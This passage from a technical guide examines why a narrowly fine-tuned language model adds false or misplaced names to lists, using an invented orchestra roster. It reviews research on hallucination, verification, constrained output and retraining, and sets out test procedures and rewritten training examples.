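| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording and meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

The losses depended far more on wording than on meaning. The training wording is the safest choice for facts in the fine-tuning data, but it may be the riskiest for other facts. After learning "Who plays the harp?", the orchestra model might do worse on "Who played the drums in the Beatles?" than on "Name the Beatles' drummer". A tester can check this with a few such pairs of prompts about facts the model knew before fine-tuning.

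Dang and colleagues attribute the losses to weaker attention to the name in the question. When they kept the model's attention outputs close to their original values during fine-tuning, the losses on the affected type of fact shrank, which supports that explanation. Finishing the fine-tuning with some known facts also restored most of the lost accuracy.

### What a model says when it does not know

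*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* offers an explanation for the content of the guesses. A model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. The best guess of this kind is

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i),$$

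where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the wanted answer to question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ doesn't depend on the question, so it is a blind guess that the model can use for anything unfamiliar.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. In one, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, they were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's answers approached an even spread, while the second model's moved towards half B and half C. Both models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

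A second experiment used trivia questions with written answers. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to random questions instead, the model gave that reply about equally often regardless of the question. Which questions have these answers therefore matters more than how many there are.

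Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on the dataset that was half unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and abstained on the rest, and 61.8% of its answers were correct. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

For the orchestra model, the blind guess would be drawn from the players' names, and the most frequent names would be the most likely. Its guesses should therefore mostly be misplaced items, like Greta Vandrey, because those names occur in the training answers. Anselm Roke fits this prediction less well, unless the model has learned what the players' names look like without learning each one. The blind guess would also be a single name, like the training answers, so it doesn't explain a long list as well as it explains which false names appear.

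### Why training and scoring reward guesses

In their theoretical work, Kalai and colleagues treat guessing as a statistical problem that begins in pre-training. They compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a statement is true. Any language model can act as such a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If it makes many mistakes as a judge, it must also write many false statements:

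$$\text{error rate}\;\geq\;2\times\text{misjudgement rate}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta.$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. For birthdays, the middle term is tiny because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If the model would misjudge 10% of birthday statements and $\delta$ is small, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

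Facts without a pattern are the hardest to judge. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The violinists' names have no pattern either, and a name that appears in only one training answer is an obvious risk. But the theory applies to pre-training on a large body of text, so it doesn't predict an error rate for a small fine-tune.

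Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual scoring discourages it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess then gains

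$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The same arithmetic applies to each name on a list. Suppose the model has listed three violinists and the next name has a 10% chance of being right. If the score counts only correct names, adding that name raises it by 0.1 points on average. If each wrong name also subtracts a point, adding it lowers the score by 0.8 points on average. A developer who chooses between fine-tuned models by recall alone may therefore select the one that guesses most.

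Researchers trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They add that recurring regularities such as grammar don't produce the same unavoidable errors. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues also argue that false answers aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

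### When a list runs out of true items

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what happens when a model runs out of correct items. They wrote 95 list questions about well-known subjects. Each question had at most 15 correct answers, but the prompt asked for 25. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five. They tested models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

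The researchers labelled each entry as correct, repeated or hallucinated. They counted every new wrong entry as hallucinated, so that label covers both misplaced and fabricated items. The lists usually began with correct items, followed by hallucinated ones and then repeats. For every combination of model and dataset, this order was far more regular than chance would produce.

Stronger models made errors that were harder to notice. Larger Pythia models gave more correct items and fewer repeats, but also more false items. Pre-training on more text had the same effect. Raising the temperature also reduced repeats, but it led to more false items and fewer correct ones.

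When the researchers replaced the subjects of list questions with invented people, such as a fictitious manga artist, the Pythia models never abstained. About 15% of the entries from models with fewer than a billion parameters were false, and over 30% of those from larger models were. Most of the other entries were repeats.

Instruction training, like greater size, generally led to fewer repeats and more false items. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its instruction-trained version gave fewer correct items, fewer repeats and fewer false items, because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. But the share of false items among those it gave was about the same or slightly higher.

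Nearly all the instruction-trained models gave more false items when they were told to list only "facts you are sure of" and to stop when they had no more. For base models, the researchers instead added three examples of lists that ended properly. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then often moved to another subject at the end of a list, but Pythia and OLMo changed little.

Missing knowledge can't explain all of these errors. A model that lists the five Olympic colours first evidently knows them, and it adds 20 more because the prompt asks for 25, much like the models that padded lists from documents. The researchers therefore also tested prompts without a number. Larger Pythia models still gave more false items per list than smaller ones (6.2 against 2.9) and fewer repeats (9.7 against 16.4). But base models like these seldom end a list on their own, so this is weak evidence about a chat model that has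 learned to stop.

The point where the false names start is still a useful clue. If they start after only two real violinists, the model could not retrieve any more real names. It may not have learned the other two, or the question's wording may not elicit them.

### Asking about each item separately

Asking a model about each fact separately can show whether it lacks the fact or knows it but fails to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used this method with recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They described one of two similar scientists and added a fact that ruled out the other. In the hardest version, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many of these errors occurred even though the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly.

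For the violinists, the tester needs questions in the training wording, in reverse, and in yes-or-no form:

| Question | Purpose | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name a violinist | Training wording | Any of the four |
| What does Piers Lansby play? | Reverse order | The violin |
| Does Piers Lansby play the violin? | Yes or no | Yes |
| Does Greta Vandrey play the violin? | Control with a real player | No |
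| Does Anselm Roke play the violin? | Control with an invented name | No, or a statement that the orchestra has no such player |

1. Ask every question in a new conversation, so that names from earlier answers can't influence later ones.
2. Ask "Name a violinist" at least 40 times at a temperature above zero, and count how often each name appears. A violinist with a 10% chance of appearing each time has a 12% chance of being absent from 20 answers, but only a 1.5% chance of being absent from 40.
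3. Ask the reverse and yes-or-no questions about all four violinists, several other players and several invented names, with repeated answers to each.
4. Compare the yes-or-no answers for violinists and non-violinists. If the model says "yes" for 95% of the violinists and 90% of the others, it is mostly agreeing with the question. The "yes" answers alone would look almost perfect.
5. Put two or three training questions about other instruments, with their answers, before "List all the violinists". If the missing violinists return, the model had stored their names. The examples may also shorten the list, so look at which names return and not at the length.

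The combined answers point to different causes:

| "Name a violinist" | Reverse and yes-or-no questions | "List all the violinists" | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four names appear | Correct | The four names, then false ones | Trouble stopping, or a learned wording cue |
| All four names appear | Wrong or near chance | The four names only | Facts learned in one direction, which doesn't harm the list |
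| All four names appear | Correct or wrong | Violinists missing, false names in their place | The new wording doesn't reach the stored names |
| Few of the four appear | Correct | Violinists missing, false names in their place | Facts learned from name to instrument, as from player profiles |
| Lansby never appears | No better for Lansby than for an invented name | Lansby missing | The model probably never learned that Lansby is a violinist |
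| Vandrey appears often | The model says that Vandrey plays the violin | Vandrey included in most runs | The model has learned something false about her |

A correct answer is stronger evidence about what the model knows than a wrong one. If the model reliably gives Lansby's instrument, it has the fact, but if it fails, the question may have failed to elicit a fact it learned. The orchestra model's fine-tuning included no yes-or-no questions, so it may answer one with a name. The tester should count such replies separately, because they have the wrong form and don't show whether the model knows the fact.

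Several causes can occur together, so the tester should apply the table to each name. In the six-name reply, only the last two names need explaining. If the model answers a direct question by saying that Greta Vandrey plays the cello, it has the right fact and added her to the list anyway. If it answers that she plays the violin, it would probably include her even in a list of the right length.

To check Anselm Roke, the tester can repeat the list request several times and see whether the name returns. A guess often changes from run to run. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. If different invented names follow the four violinists each time, the model is guessing. If Roke appears in almost every run, the tester should search the training data for similar names, such as a misspelled player or two names merged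 into one.

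## Reducing false items

A developer can change the request, check each name, limit the names the model may use, or retrain the model. Most of these remedies also remove some true names, so each one needs a test for omissions as well as false items. Researchers have tested changing the request and checking names on lists. They have tested the main methods for training models to handle varied wording only on classification and short questions, so the value of these methods for a narrowly fine-tuned list model is an inference.

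### Changing the request

The easiest step is to delete any number the task doesn't need, including numbers in an output schema that users never see. Barali and Paudel report that 7.7% of 9,542 schemas from real software require at least one entry in some list. If a schema requires this for a list of bassoonists, the model has no valid way to report that the Lindmoor orchestra has none.

The request can also allow an empty answer, as in "List all the bassoonists. If there are none, say so." Barali and Paudel's "fewer is fine" line shortened overlong lists but increased omissions, and it had a smaller effect on documents with no true item. With a minimum of one in the prompt, models wrongly listed something in 42.3% of those cases without the line and 31.8% with it, so the line is worth including but does not eliminate the error.

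The best wording depends on whether missing true items or adding false ones is worse. Across all of Barali and Paudel's documents, models found 91% of the true items when the software enforced a minimum, compared with 83% when the request gave no number, but the enforced minimum also led to the most padding. "Up to k" gave the best balance, with an F1 of 0.60 against 0.53 for no number, even though it made more lists too long. Barali and Paudel calculated these scores after seeing their results, so a developer should test "up to" before relying on it.

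Another option is to avoid the list request. A program could ask the orchestra model "Name a violinist" 40 times and keep the names that appear often. Every prompt would then match the training wording, and the model would never have to end a list. This method is untested, and the developer would have to decide how often a name must appear to be kept.

### Checking each name separately

The best-known checking method dates from 2023. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own answer in four steps:

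1. The model writes a first answer. In one example, a list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton.
2. The model writes questions that would expose mistakes, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. The model answers those questions. Here it correctly answered "Chicago".
4. The model writes a new list that takes the answers into account, and this one leaves Clinton out.

The tests used Llama 65B, a base model, and 56 questions of the form "Who are some [profession]s who were born in [city]?" The correct names came from Wikidata, a public database. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the checking questions in a single prompt that included its first list. In the two-step version, it answered them in a second prompt without that list. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt.

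| Method | Correct names per list | Wrong names per list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list, no checking | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

Two-step checking removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the correct ones. Hiding the first list from the model during checking probably helped, because models tend to repeat mistakes that are already in their context. Each question had about 600 correct answers in Wikidata, so even the unchecked lists were far from complete. The test therefore shows that checking raises the share of correct names in a list, but it provides little evidence about whether checking could produce a complete list.

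The method works because models answer narrow questions better than broad ones. Only about 17% of the names in the first lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. The two figures measure different things, since a correct answer such as "Chicago" can show that a name is wrong. Open questions also worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions, with precision of 0.22 compared with 0.19 on a harder set of list questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues give examples of ChatGPT agreeing with whatever the question stated.

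For the orchestra, the program should therefore ask "What does Greta Vandrey play?" rather than "Does Greta Vandrey play the violin?" But because of the reversal curse, the model might give the wrong instrument for Piers Lansby, and the program would then delete a real violinist. A developer should use this check only if the model has passed the reverse questions described earlier.

He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, built a similar check with a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer each checking question several times and took the majority answer. If each answer were independently right 70% of the time, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time, but voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

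On similar birthplace questions, 84.7% of the claims in the final answers were correct. On QAMParI, which has harder questions such as which books Pauline Baynes illustrated, only 14.2% were correct. The figures for unchecked answers were 19.4% and 6.1%, but those answers came from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of using a larger model.

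He and colleagues also had several smaller models write the final birthplace answers from facts that Llama 3.3 70B had verified. Precision ranged from 53.4% to 86.0%, so a model that rewrites a checked list can put false content back into it. With a plain list of names, an ordinary program can delete the entries that fail the check, so no model needs to rewrite the list.

The main drawback of checking is the number of extra answers it requires. Checking a six-name list with five votes per name takes 30 answers, plus the first list and the questions. Checking also does little to reduce omissions, as Chen and colleagues found when they planted errors in lists of synonyms.

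Both of these list tests used models from 2023 and 2024 that had not been narrowly fine-tuned. A 2026 study instead trained models to do this checking, but tested them on single facts, not lists. Its results are below, with the other training methods.

### Limiting the names the model can use

A closed list of permitted names is the strongest protection against fabricated items. A developer can put the names in the prompt, have software retrieve them for each request, or restrict the output to those names.

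Supplying the names helps because the model no longer has to recall them, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found when they supplied Wikipedia pages. On questions with several correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B gave 30.9% of the correct answers when relying on memory and 52.5% when He and colleagues supplied passages from Wikipedia.

But a model can still depart from the text in its prompt. He et al. gave models a set of facts and asked for a text that contained all of them and nothing else. GPT-4o fully succeeded in only 28% of its texts, averaged over six kinds of writing task. Copying names from a roster is easier than writing a biography from 50 facts, so models probably fail less often on lists.

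The same experiment suggests that a supplied roster could fail if it contradicts what the model has learned. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score was 83.5% when the facts described the person named in the request, but fell to 23.7% when the researchers replaced that person's name with another famous one. If fine-tuning taught the orchestra model that Vandrey is a violinist, the model might ignore a roster that lists her as a cellist.

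Long lists are harder still. *Models output is not matching training data with 1200+ specific names*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a model that altered exercise names after a developer fine-tuned it on about 1,200 of them. One reply suggested narrowing the candidates with a database search before the model sees them. Another guessed that a model could copy about 50 names reliably, but not 1,200. Both replies are opinions rather than measurements, but narrowing the list first is sensible.

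Constrained output is stricter than a prompt. The software blocks every token that would start or continue a name outside the permitted list, so the model can't write "Anselm Roke" or misspell "Oldenkamp". The model can still write "Greta Vandrey", because her name is on the orchestra's roster.

Blocking fabricated names can even make misplaced ones more common. Suppose the model has listed all four violinists, and the second column below shows the probabilities for its next step. When the software blocks Roke, it divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.6.

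| Next step | Without the restriction | With Roke blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Anselm Roke | 0.40 | 0 |
| Greta Vandrey | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Another real player | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In this hypothetical example, the chance of adding a false name falls from 70% to 50%, but the chance of adding a misplaced one rises from 30% to 50%. The effect follows from the arithmetic whenever the model's preferred name is unavailable.

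Preventing misplaced items requires information about who plays what. The roster in the prompt can give each player's instrument, or the software can permit only the names in the violin section, which means it already has the list the user wants. If the developer has a reliable database, the safest design is to use the model only to recognize that the user wants the full violin section, and have the software print the names from the database.

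### Training on varied wordings

Retraining costs more, but it can help when the developer has no database or needs the model to answer from memory. The simplest method is to vary the wording of the fine-tuning questions. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *PAFT* with Llama 3 8B on five benchmarks of reasoning and reading comprehension. They had ten language models write prompts, used 400 of the prompts in training, and switched to a different one every few steps. They then tested the model with 50 prompts left out of training.

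With the default settings, average accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 81.9% for a model trained on one human-written prompt. The standard deviation across test prompts fell from 4.8 points to 1.3. About ten good training prompts usually gave most of the gain. However, the same ten language models wrote the training and test prompts, so real users' wordings may differ more.

The model trained with PAFT also finished the tests in about a fifth of the time that the single-prompt model needed, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its writing fewer tokens. Shorter answers are an advantage on a benchmark where each question has one short answer, but in a list they could leave out correct items.

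Other methods directly train the model to treat paraphrases alike. Sun and colleagues added a term to the loss that grows when two wordings of the same request lead to different predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(p_t^{\text{paraphrase}},\,p_t^{\text{original}}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $p_t$ is the set of probabilities for the token at position $t$, KL measures how much two such sets differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Because $p_t$ includes the probability of the end marker, the term would also push the model to stop at the same point under both wordings of a list task, although Sun and colleagues tested only classification and multiple-choice questions.

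Sun and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra values that the software places before each prompt. When they instead trained all the weights of a Flan-T5 model on paraphrased instructions, its score with unfamiliar instructions on BIG-bench Lite fell from 51.9% to 42.3%, and adding the new term hardly helped. PAFT probably avoided this drop because it trained and tested on the same tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues retrained a general model on about 1,000 examples and tested it on other tasks. A developer who adds paraphrases should also check the model's other abilities.

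Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compared internal representations instead of predictions. For a request with representation $h$, they added the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\operatorname{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\operatorname{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}},$$

where $h^+$ represents a paraphrase with the same input and answer, and each $h_j^-$ represents the same instruction with a different input and answer. The function sim measures similarity, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. The loss falls as the paraphrase moves closer to the original request and the other examples move further away.

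For lists, the choice of these pairs would be critical. "Who are the violinists?" is a suitable paraphrase of "List all the violinists", but "Name a violinist" belongs among the contrasting examples. Treating "Name a violinist" as a paraphrase too would train the model to ignore the quantifier.

In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned smaller models on questions and answers written by a stronger model, GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote four paraphrases of each question and answered them. It then shortened the answers and chose the best of them for each paraphrase.

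Using four paraphrases worked better than using two, but much of the gain in consistency came from fine-tuning itself. Llama 3 8B's consistency score, which measures how well answers to paraphrases agree on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22 to 0.50 after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, and to 0.53 with the GPT-4 data. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell after the fine-tuning.

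The table compares accuracy on wordings that were not in the training data. The comparison model is the original model for Sun and colleagues and an ordinary fine-tune for the other three.

| Method | Model and test | Comparison model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, five benchmarks | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Alpaca-7B, BIG-bench Lite | 42.9% | 46.6% |
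| Yan and colleagues | Alpaca, ten classification datasets | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| Raj and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 52.3% | 53.1% |

The last gain was measured on about 80 questions and may be due to chance. The rows use different models and tests, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods. PAFT is the simplest to apply to the orchestra data and has the largest measured gain, so it is the natural one to try first.

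### Training the model to stop and to decline

Varying the wording doesn't teach a model how long a list should be. If all the orchestra's training answers contain one name, a model that treats every wording alike may give one name every time. The training data also need to include complete lists of different lengths, including lists of one, and questions whose correct answer is "nobody". The closest evidence comes from Santillana's small models, whose output became more complete and more precise after training on complete explanations.

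*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) measured a known drawback of training a model to decline, using trivia questions with one answer. It compared plain refusal training, which teaches a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong, with the paper's own method, VeriFY. VeriFY teaches a model to write a first answer, ask and answer a checking question, answer the original question again, and abstain if its two answers to the original question disagree.

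The VeriFY training examples necessarily contain some wrong first answers. The researchers left these in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the model learned how to respond to a wrong answer without learning to produce it.

They also counted needless refusals, which are questions that the original model answered correctly and the retrained model declined.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Needless refusals |
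|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 79.9% | 14.8% | Not applicable |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain refusal | 70.2% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VeriFY | 75.0% | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.1% | 32.2% | Not applicable |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain refusal | 52.9% | 7.9% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | VeriFY | 60.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% |

Both methods greatly reduced Qwen's wrong answers, and VeriFY kept more of the correct ones. Llama made fewer mistakes to begin with, and VeriFY removed about as many of its correct answers as wrong ones. A developer should therefore measure how often a model is wrong before training it to decline.

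### Ten rewritten examples for the orchestra

The table below shows ten of the orchestra's 400 training examples, rewritten to add questions containing "all" and responses in which the model declines to answer. Every player appears in several other examples, so replacing these ten doesn't remove any facts.

| Original question | New question | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name a flautist | List all the flautists | Sunniva Kjelle and Dario Penhale |
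| Who plays the flute? | Who are the flautists? | Sunniva Kjelle and Dario Penhale |
| Name a flautist | Name three flautists | There are only two: Sunniva Kjelle and Dario Penhale |
| Name a viola player | List all the viola players | Emeka Strand, Liv Tarrow and Joss Amberlin |
| Who plays the viola? | Name some viola players | Liv Tarrow and Emeka Strand |
| Name a viola player | What does Joss Amberlin play? | The viola |
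| Who plays the cello? | List all the cellists | Greta Vandrey |
| Name a trumpeter | Does the orchestra have any trumpeters? | Yes, Corin Webbly |
| Name an oboist | List all the trombonists | There are none |
| Who plays the oboe? | Does the orchestra have any trombonists? | No |

The four "List all" questions have answers with two, three, one and no names, so the phrase doesn't predict the length of the list, in line with the balancing described earlier. The viola questions show that "all" and "some" can need different answers. The question about Joss Amberlin trains the model to recall the instrument from the name, which it would need to do to check each name later.

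None of the new examples lists the violinists, bassoonists or harpists, because the test needs those groups. None uses the wording "Give the name of every …" either, so the tester can still use it as a new wording. Ten examples illustrate the pattern but are probably too few to change the model reliably. A developer should plan for a few hundred, about as many as Hu, Luo and colleagues needed for false premises. Ideally, the examples would cover several invented orchestras.

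### Telling success from brevity

A model can avoid false names by giving very short lists. The invented numbers below show how two retrained models might compare with the original fine-tune. The orchestra has four violinists, one harpist and no bassoonist.

| Test result | Original fine-tune | Successful retraining | Too brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "List all the violinists": true names per reply | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
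| "List all the violinists": false names per reply | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "List all the bassoonists": replies that name someone | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| "List all the harpists": replies that say there are none | 0% | 2% | 40% |

The model in the last column now leaves out almost half of the violinists and often answers that the orchestra has no harpist, although it looks best when judged only by false names and the bassoonists. The successful model occasionally makes a mistake but gives nearly complete lists.

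The needless refusals that Altinisik and colleagues counted have a simple equivalent for lists. If $L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are a model's lists before and after retraining, and $V$ is the true set, then the share of true names that survived is

$$\frac{|L_{\text{before}}\cap L_{\text{after}}\cap V|}{|L_{\text{before}}\cap V|}.$$

If the old list contained all four violinists and the new one has only Oldenkamp and Reyl, the share is 50%. The tester should average this share over repeated runs and many groups, because a single short reply may be due to chance.

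If true names are missing, the tester can repeat the "Name a violinist" test. If all four names still appear, the developer should add more examples of complete, longer lists. If Lansby no longer appears, the developer should add more examples about him.

The tester should then repeat the violinist test with "Give the name of every violinist". If the model gives four names after "List all" but still adds Anselm Roke after "every", it has learned one more wording without learning to handle new ones, and the training data need more variety.
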